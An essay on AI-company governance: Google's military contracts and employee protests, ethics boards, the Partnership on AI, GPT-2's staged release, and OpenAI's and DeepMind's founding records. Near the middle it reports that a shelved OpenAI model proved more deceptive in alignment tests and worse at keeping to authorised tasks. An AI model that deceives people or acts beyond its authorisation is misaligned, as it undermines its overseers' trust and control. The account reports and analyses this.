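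Under the new principles, Google weighs every project's benefits against its risks. It also considers whether a customer wants custom-built technology or widely available general technology, a distinction that mattered a great deal in 2026.

Early that year the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted similar terms.

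Google's employees tried to repeat their success of 2018. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," they wrote, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They also pointed out that Google would not be able to see what the military did with its models on classified networks. Bloomberg reported the letter on 27 April. Google signed a deal for such work at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

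Google's contract with the Pentagon says the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers told Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that this wording puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, added that Google has to remove any safety filter that stops the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's contract seemed less permissive to him, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

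In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The company apparently still refuses to build a particular weapon but will sell general access to a model that the buyer may use in one. This distinction is weak because a capable general model makes the custom-built product less necessary.

The wording of the 2018 pledge probably would not have prevented the deal, because a general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to be a weapon. But the pledge would have given people who objected something definite to cite. According to Alex Turner, a researcher who left over the deal, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told staff that the principles had not changed. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner answered that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves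 out of it later. Turner's argument is stronger, since Hassabis had co-written the post that announced the new principles.

### Why employees could move a company

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the most careful explanation of the employees' success in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses two bodies of theory to explain six years of campaigns.

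Belfield discusses *epistemic communities*, networks of experts with recognised authority in a field who share beliefs about how it works and what policy should be. His example is the scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers were similarly close. They went to the same few conferences, published openly on the same websites and knew one another, so a campaign could gather signatures quickly. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they suspected one of its centres of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. The university soon promised not to develop such weapons.

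The other theory is about bargaining. Workers have power over an employer if they can impose costs on it by refusing to agree, and can bear their own costs of refusing. Belfield took five conditions from labour economics and thought four of them favoured AI researchers:

- Large technology companies sell to the public and depend on its goodwill. Their products also need constant maintenance.
- Researchers were hard to replace, and a company could not carry on with a skeleton staff.
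- Demand for them exceeded supply. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- They were willing to act. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.
- The legal structure of bargaining was against them, because few belonged to unions and many had signed agreements not to disclose what they knew.

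In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis said there were not enough researchers, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". He said the best thing they could do was vote with their feet.

Belfield also thought that Google's managers and the Pentagon wrongly believed they could settle the matter between themselves, and were unprepared for a third party whose consent they turned out to need.

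The theory fits Maven well, but this may be weak evidence for it because Belfield developed it after the event. The other campaigns of 2018 had mixed results. In November about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, which helped end a rule that had sent full-time employees' complaints to private arbitration. But letters from employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce about work for US immigration and border agencies had no clear success. Google's employees also had to campaign separately against Dragonfly, a secret project for a censored Chinese search engine, and two of them complained that fighting one dubious project after another was unsustainable.

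### Belfield's forecast and the campaign of 2026

Belfield expected most of the favourable conditions to continue, but he was unsure whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand and whether a much larger community would stay united. The 2026 dispute is a fairly good test because it involved the same company and the same issue.

The 2026 letter eventually collected about 1,000 signatures, from roughly 0.5% of the 190,000 or so employees of Google's parent company, compared with nearly 5% in 2018. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the organisers described the 2026 signatories as AI researchers and many employees had not heard about the deal. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Google never clearly announced it to staff.

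Part of the reason for that silence is that Google had learned from the 2018 protest. Belfield had listed internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the community's strengths, and he hoped that people would develop them further. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google instead shut many of the mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought that layoffs and managers' belief that AI might replace engineers had weakened employees' position. Belfield's forecast left out the possibility that an employer would reorganise to make the next protest harder.

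A larger change was that refusing had become riskier. In 2018 Google risked losing some contracts. By 2026 the government had just tried to punish Anthropic for refusing, and several of Google's competitors had already agreed. Employees can win a dispute only if they can hurt the company more than the other side can. Even if Google's researchers were as scarce as ever, the Pentagon had become much more threatening.

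The best AI researchers were still scarce, and Turner's campaign relied on this. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but could not easily replace a few top researchers. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and wanted him to tell Pichai that he would leave if Google signed. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to Dean, who then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

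Turner suspects that Dean never made the threat. This is a guess, based mostly on how little the contract conceded. If Turner is right, the events of 2026 do not show whether scarcity still gives researchers power, because the person with the most power did not use it. Dean did leave Google that summer, but Turner found no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

Belfield wrote in 2020 that the protests had "perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies, and in Google's case he was right. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract eight years earlier. Their reluctance made Google a less attractive supplier for a while but didn't stop the deal.

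The protests continued after Google signed. In May DeepMind's British staff began trying to form a union, which would be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A union would address the one condition that Belfield thought was against them in 2020. A Google director resigned in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The engineer Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to make electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October. Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that it was no longer possible to work for a company that was going to help kill people. Researchers are leaving, as Hassabis recommended, but Google has so far kept the contract.

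### Google's outside ethics council

Google's principles did not specify who would decide whether a project complied with them. On 26 March 2019 the company partly addressed this by announcing the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness. They included a philosopher, an economist who studied privacy, several computer scientists and a former US deputy secretary of state.

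Google's council also included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal over her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, whose appointment looked tactless so soon after Maven. One member, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council.

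Google said it had wanted a range of opinions and found that the council could not work "in the current environment". It promised to get outside advice in other ways. Google's explanation has some merit, because a council that advises on technology used by everyone should probably include some conservatives, and no list of eight people would have pleased all of Google's staff and all of its critics in Congress.

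The employees replied that James's views were directly relevant to the council's work. AI systems were already making more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and the employees did not think that someone who opposed legal protections for one of those groups should advise on fairness. Other critics thought the dispute over members distracted from a worse problem, which was that the council would have had little power whoever its members were. It could only advise, it would meet for a few days a year, and Google did not have to tell it about a controversial project before going ahead.

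That last criticism seems the most important. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest asking what a board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it has. Nearly all of the public argument in 2019 was about who sat on Google's council. If Google had replaced James with someone uncontroversial, the council would have lasted longer but had no more power.

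A longer-lived advisory board can influence a company even without a veto. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project. The members knew enough about the company to recognise that it had bypassed them, and their resignations embarrassed it. Google's council never met, so its members never had that kind of influence.

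Google did not revive the council and relied instead on people inside the company. In late 2020 and early 2021 it forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its Ethical AI team, after a dispute about a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said the paper ignored recent work on reducing those harms, and that Gebru had resigned. Green points out that such models were central to Google's business, and that the company was telling researchers to "strike a positive tone" in papers on sensitive topics.

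In 2026 Turner wrote a 25-page plan for a review body more modest than an outside council. Its seven members, two of them from Google's cloud business, would advise on contracts like the Pentagon's and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Managers could overrule the body, but a yearly report to AI staff would have to include any such decision. Hassabis passed the plan to two senior policy staff, and Turner had received no assessment of it by the time Google signed. Turner is not a neutral source on his own campaign. Still, Google's internal review had stopped the drone swarm bid only two months before, so some people at the company could reject a project, though outsiders cannot find out how often they do.

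### The Partnership on AI

The industry's joint response was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. Apple joined a few months later. The companies wanted to develop best practices, improve public understanding of AI and support socially beneficial uses. They said the partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Non-profit organisations and academics were to have as many seats on the board as companies. The first executive director, Terah Lyons, had worked on AI policy in the White House.

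By the time Belfield wrote, the partnership had over 90 members, including universities, campaign groups and news organisations. It gave the companies a regular place to meet their critics, which few industries set up so early. Its best-known early publication, from April 2019, covered risk-scoring programs in American courts, like the one ProPublica had investigated in 2016. The partnership listed ten requirements for such programs and concluded that existing ones were unfit for deciding who should be detained.

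Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked with the partnership as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took a very different view of its work on criminal justice. In a 2019 article that Green discusses, he argued that the partnership consistently made recommendations that suited its corporate members, because it turned a political question about prisons into a technical one about software. A list of ten requirements implies that a good enough program would be acceptable, and many campaigners wanted no such programs. But selling risk scores to courts was not the main business of the companies that founded the partnership, so they had fairly little to lose when it told courts not to rely on the scores.

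The departures from the partnership are harder to explain away. Baidu, the only large Chinese member, left in 2020. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the same year, saying that it saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the partnership and had not found that membership changed the attitude of the companies. Its judgement deserves more weight than most outside criticism because it had been a member, though it was only one of about a hundred.

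The partnership carried on publishing. In 2020 it launched a database of accidents and other harms involving AI, which a separate non-profit later took over, and in 2023 it issued guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. Other researchers have made good use of the database. The guidance is voluntary, and it is hard to find a product that a member withdrew because of it.

The partnership's role has also shrunk as the technology has become more dangerous. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a smaller group, the Frontier Model Forum, to work on the safety of the most powerful models. It had no campaign groups among its members. The partnership remains a place for discussion and soft law, much as its founders described it. Nobody had promised that membership would stop companies from accepting the Pentagon's terms on lawful use, and by May 2026 three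 of the partnership's founders, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had done so.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

Of the four cases, only OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 began with a company's fear of its own technology. GPT-2 was a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on about eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in a suitable style. Its most famous output was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which OpenAI admitted took ten tries.

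On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not publish the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, but it thought researchers would eventually have to decide which results were too dangerous to publish and should start practising. It had said much the same in its charter the year before.

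Over the next nine months it released the rest in steps. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released model |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI called its approach a *staged release*. Schuett and colleagues explain that the company publishes a small model, watches for misuse, and publishes a larger one only if it finds nothing serious. The method assumes that misuse of the small model gives some warning about the larger one, and that the developer will notice that misuse.

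Many researchers scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of preventing others from checking its results. Other laboratories had similar models. Journalists had seen GPT-2 before most scientists did, which led to headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. Suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity grew when it set up a profit-making company less than a month later and began looking for investors.

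OpenAI certainly got publicity. It is unclear whether it wanted publicity more than caution, and it could have wanted both. It also gave the larger models to outside researchers to study, reported results that were inconvenient for its own case, and then released everything, none of which a publicity stunt would have needed.

In November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI had not found them doing it. There was stronger evidence that someone could misuse it. In a study by researchers at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found a GPT-2 news article credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that with some extra training the model would write propaganda for extremist groups.

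This suggests that the danger was smaller than the February headlines implied, probably because GPT-2 still wandered off the subject and people who wanted fake news could write it cheaply themselves. It does not prove that the fear was silly, since watching public forums is a poor way to catch a government's propaganda unit and machine-written text carries no label. The misuse that OpenAI had described came later, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported closing the accounts of five covert influence operations, including some from Russia, China and Iran.

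The delay could not have lasted much longer in any case. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding back a model delays access to it only until someone else reproduces it, which in this case took roughly six months. The delay cost OpenAI little, since GPT-2 was not a product and earned nothing.

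Anthropic faced a similar choice in April 2026 with a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had been at OpenAI when it released GPT-2. Anthropic said that the new model was much better at hacking than earlier ones, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first. Critics again raised the charge of hype. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

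Anthropic had better grounds for caution than OpenAI in 2019, because it was responding to a measurable ability. It also used the delay better. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can repair it, but during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, the public could do little to prepare for fake text except become more suspicious. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. It kept the model on its own computers, so it could change those safeguards later. OpenAI gave up that option when it published GPT-2 for anyone to download.

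In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. This concern about what the model itself might do was much closer to the danger that Nick Bostrom described in 2014 than the 2019 worry about what people would do with a model.

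A staged release would not have helped much here. A smaller model may be too weak to deceive anyone, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how the larger one would behave, and keeping a model off the market does not protect the company that still runs it. Shelving a finished product costs far more than holding back a research project did, which makes it better evidence that OpenAI took its own tests seriously. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Researchers could eventually download GPT-2 and judge whether OpenAI had exaggerated, but the public never got GPT-6.1 Astra and has to rely on what OpenAI and its employees have told reporters.

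## Internal records of DeepMind and OpenAI, released later

By the summer of 2016, when DeepMind answered the White House consultation without mentioning loss of control, its founders had been negotiating with Google over safety and oversight for more than two years. Outsiders knew little about the talks at the time. The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind published in March 2026. The records from OpenAI are its founders' emails and text messages, which started to become public in 2024 because Elon Musk sued the company.

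Neither Mallaby's book nor the emails are neutral. Mallaby interviewed Demis Hassabis for over thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page about the book, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and much of the story is therefore Hassabis's version. Mallaby also drew on people with reason to contradict Hassabis, including Mustafa Suleyman, his now-estranged co-founder, and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist. The emails have one advantage, which is that their writers did not know how things would turn out. But lawyers on each side chose which ones to release, and the lawsuit was about money and corporate structure. The emails contain very little about AI safety research, but that may only be because nobody needed it as evidence.

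### The conditions of the 2014 sale

DeepMind's founders worried about AI before most of the famous warnings, but they were also running out of money. Peter Thiel, who had invested in 2010, would not put in more after 2012. Musk, another early investor, tried to buy the company in early 2014. Facebook offered more than Google, but according to Mallaby, Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

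The founders attached safety conditions to the sale. Google agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and to set up a board to oversee ethics and safety, which Suleyman wanted most. The agreement came six months before Nick Bostrom's book and a year before the open letter, and its conditions went well beyond the research that the letter would recommend. But the founders gave up most of their power to enforce those conditions when they sold the company.

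### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. Hassabis hoped that the best AI scientists would eventually work in a single team, something like the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would have to cut corners to beat a rival. The meeting failed. Four months later Musk and Hoffman were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, they used what they had learned at the meeting to "double-cross" Hassabis.

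The emails suggest that the idea for a rival to DeepMind did not come from the August meeting about how to oversee it. Sam Altman had proposed a new laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015 and sent him a fairly detailed plan on 24 June. Musk replied the same day, "Agree on all". He had therefore already agreed to help start a competitor when he attended the August meeting.

Musk has since given a different reason for founding OpenAI. He says he argued about AI at a party with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, dates the argument to 2013, while the New York Times put it at a birthday party in July 2015. If the newspaper is right, the argument happened after Musk had accepted Altman's plan and cannot have been his reason for accepting it. Isaacson's date fits better with Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind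 in early 2014.

### A board of nine

After the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's founders wanted a more formal arrangement. They planned a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent ones. Neither side would have a majority, so the independent members would usually decide any dispute between the laboratory and its owner. By 2016 there was a term sheet, an outline of a deal that the parties agree on before lawyers write the contract.

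Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google. This was a strong objection from Google's point of view, because the plan would have required it to keep funding a laboratory whose board could outvote it by six to three, while Google was building AI into search, translation and most of its other products. The founders' case for outside oversight depended on AI becoming enormously important, but Google became less willing to share control of AI as its importance grew.

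Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind become more independent, although he also donated to OpenAI. This was not much money for a leading laboratory. Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, guessed in January 2018 that DeepMind was spending about half a billion dollars a year, not counting computing. At that rate, the pledge would have lasted two years at most. Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, made a profit of around $20 billion in 2016.

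The two sides nearly reached an agreement in 2018, but the deal failed. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had told its staff the negotiations were over.

DeepMind also closed the one outside review body that had worked. In 2016 it asked a panel of unpaid public figures to review its health division, which handled patients' records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London. The reviewers published a report each year, and in 2018 they pressed the division to be clearer about its business model and its links with Alphabet. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind its main health product would move to Google, and the panel ended. DeepMind said the panel suited a British business but not a global one. A global business with more patients would seem to need at least as much review, and Google could have widened the panel instead of closing it.

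### Hassabis's verdict

Hassabis later decided that such structures do not ensure safety, and that he could do more through personal influence inside Google. That conclusion was convenient for him, since he had lost the negotiation and stayed, but it is defensible.

The best evidence for Hassabis's view comes from OpenAI. Its board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, which most oversight bodies lack, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, which would have left the board with very little to govern. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove him, lost their seats when he returned. The meeting at SpaceX also supports Hassabis's view, because an oversight board cannot work well if its members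 have bad motives.

DeepMind never got its board of nine, so its history can't show that such a board would have failed. The company could shut the health panel whenever it liked, just as Google could shut the advisory council that it dissolved in 2019 after nine days. The board the founders had asked for was different because Alphabet would have needed other people's votes.

Personal influence has its own weaknesses, because outsiders cannot check whether anyone is using it and it depends on who holds which job. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models, and reports to Pichai (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close and that it was critical for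 humanity to get the next steps right. He may well still influence Pichai as chairman, but he left daily management just when, by his own account, the decisions were becoming most important, and nothing obliges his successor to follow his advice.

Neither method preserved the condition about military work. Hassabis still ran DeepMind when Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon in April 2026. He had also co-written the post that ended the weapons pledge, so perhaps he no longer wanted the restriction. Giving outsiders a vote serves partly to protect against founders changing their minds.

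### "Someone other than Google"

In his first message to Musk about the laboratory that became OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be better if "someone other than Google" developed it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI", with the technology belonging to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

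In June Altman added that the aim was to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had such systems seemed the safest. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the good of the world was not obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman did not explain what qualified these five, all wealthy men from the technology industry, to decide.

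Altman and Musk had also been planning a public letter calling for regulation. Altman now proposed waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He could then say that starting the project had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter.

OpenAI launched in December 2015 without such a letter. Altman had said in May that the project would of course comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. He may have meant it, since he asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. But he treated the laboratory as urgent and regulation as something that could wait, and by then OpenAI had ChatGPT to protect.

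In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted the researchers' contracts to mention it. Musk wrote back about OpenAI's structure instead. He thought the arrangement with Y Combinator muddled people's incentives and that a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. In 2024 he sued OpenAI for having adopted roughly that structure.

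### What the founders left out in public

OpenAI announced that its backers had committed $1 billion. Musk had chosen that figure three weeks earlier. Greg Brockman, who became the laboratory's chief technology officer, had been planning on $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever others did not provide, and eventually gave about $38 million.

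The founders' position on openness is more interesting. In public they favoured spreading AI widely, and the laboratory's name suggested that it would publish what it found. In January 2016 someone whose name the court record hides wrote to Musk that giving AI away was no magic solution to the safety problem and might increase the danger. The writer recommended an essay on the subject. Sutskever summarised its argument for the others:

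1. AI might improve from a modest level to a very high one quickly.
2. A safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one.
3. If OpenAI publishes everything, an unscrupulous person with enough computers can build the unsafe one first.

He did not dispute this, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup".

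This looks worse than it was, because the founders disclosed the plan in stages. Two months later, Brockman cleared with Musk an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a dangerous technology. In April 2018, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less over time for safety and security reasons. When the founders withheld GPT-2 in 2019, they were following a policy they had discussed for three years. But they did not tell the researchers they were hiring in 2016 that openness was partly a way to hire them.

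### Who would control AGI

Musk was at least as afraid in private as he was in public. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. That was far more alarming than the forecasts Katja Grace's team collected from researchers a few months later. Musk's timing was wrong, but he seems to have believed his forecast. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

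Musk therefore feared both a machine that nobody could control and one that Hassabis controlled. A second laboratory could stop one company from having the only controllable system, but it would do nothing to make an uncontrollable system safer.

In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that computers for AI were improving so quickly that within as little as four years there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. This would require the right algorithm, which he thought might take another two to four years to find. He also expected AI to have solved robotics and proved a long-standing theorem by 2020. Both predictions were much too early, but he was right that progress would depend on vast amounts of computing. This meant OpenAI would need far more money than donors were likely to give.

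Brockman met Musk around the same time and reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Two days later, Musk told the US governors that AI needed a regulator. In August, after an OpenAI program beat a professional at the video game Dota 2, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step.

The founders then spent six weeks arguing about control of the planned company. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. He also proposed to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 members and probably to 16. With 16 directors, his four would have a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

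Musk's own rules made that change less certain than he suggested. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an appointment. Musk's four could therefore have kept their majority for as long as he liked by keeping the board at seven. The other three could also have blocked appointments, but they had no reason to, because every new member would weaken Musk.

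Sutskever and Brockman saw the problem but were slow to raise it. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the negotiation that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", which they said OpenAI existed to avoid, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

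They were nearly as hard on Altman. They said that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, that they did not understand why he wanted it so badly, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also criticised themselves, admitting that they had not pushed the question of control because they were thinking about their shares. They compared this to the attitude of AI experts who ignore safety because they do not really believe they will build AGI.

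Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

The letter is the most impressive document in the collection, because its writers risked losing their main donor by sending it. But it contains almost nothing about whether an AGI would do what anyone wanted. All four men argued as if whoever ran the company would control the AGI, but Bostrom's main worry was that this might not be true.

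### Musk's departure and the Charter

In January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk figures showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading machine learning conference, while the best universities had submitted between 20 and 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. Musk passed this on, calling it the only route with any chance. The others preferred to expand OpenAI itself.

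*The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) recounts that Musk left OpenAI's board in February, citing a conflict with his work at Tesla. The conflict was real, because Tesla was competing for the same researchers, but it was a very incomplete explanation, since Musk had first failed to get control of OpenAI and then failed to move it to Tesla.

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter that April, and Musk answered that it sounded fine. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and promised to use its influence so that AGI would benefit everyone. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

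OpenAI was the only company that had promised to stop competing with a rival that was ahead. But it would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values. The only rival clearly ahead in 2018 was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had just described its head to one another as a possible dictator, so they probably would not have applied the promise to DeepMind. OpenAI has not stopped competing with anyone since, although several laboratories now have systems far beyond anything that existed in 2018.

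### The profit-making arm

In December 2018, Musk told Altman and the others that OpenAI had no chance, "not 1%", of mattering without a dramatic change. He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed billions every year.

In March 2019 OpenAI created what it called a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but the founders thought this might happen if it built an AGI.

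The company's structure included other protections. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of the directors could own shares in it. Those who did could not vote where the investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the Charter came first. Altman sent Musk the announcement five days early and asked for comments. On the day it was published, Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest in the new company.

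OpenAI also wrote in the draft announcement that it could do the most good by focusing on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022, without having created AGI.

OpenAI removed the caps on profit in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* values that stake at roughly $200 billion.

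The history of this change is the strongest argument against Hassabis's view. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the new structure, and they insisted on conditions. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. It is unclear whether the committee will ever overrule the company's managers on a profitable product. But public officials had no comparable power over Google when it ended its talks with DeepMind, because DeepMind was an ordinary subsidiary.

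### Musk v. Altman

In October 2022, after reading that investors valued OpenAI at about $20 billion, Musk texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman replied that OpenAI had offered him shares when it set up the capped-profit arm and was still happy to give him some. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts that he sued OpenAI in March 2024 and refiled the case in federal court a few months later.

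Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it and enriched themselves. He wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit structure undone, and well over $100 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his gifts came with no such conditions and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. Emails from 2017 support the lawyers' second claim.

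The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and they found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

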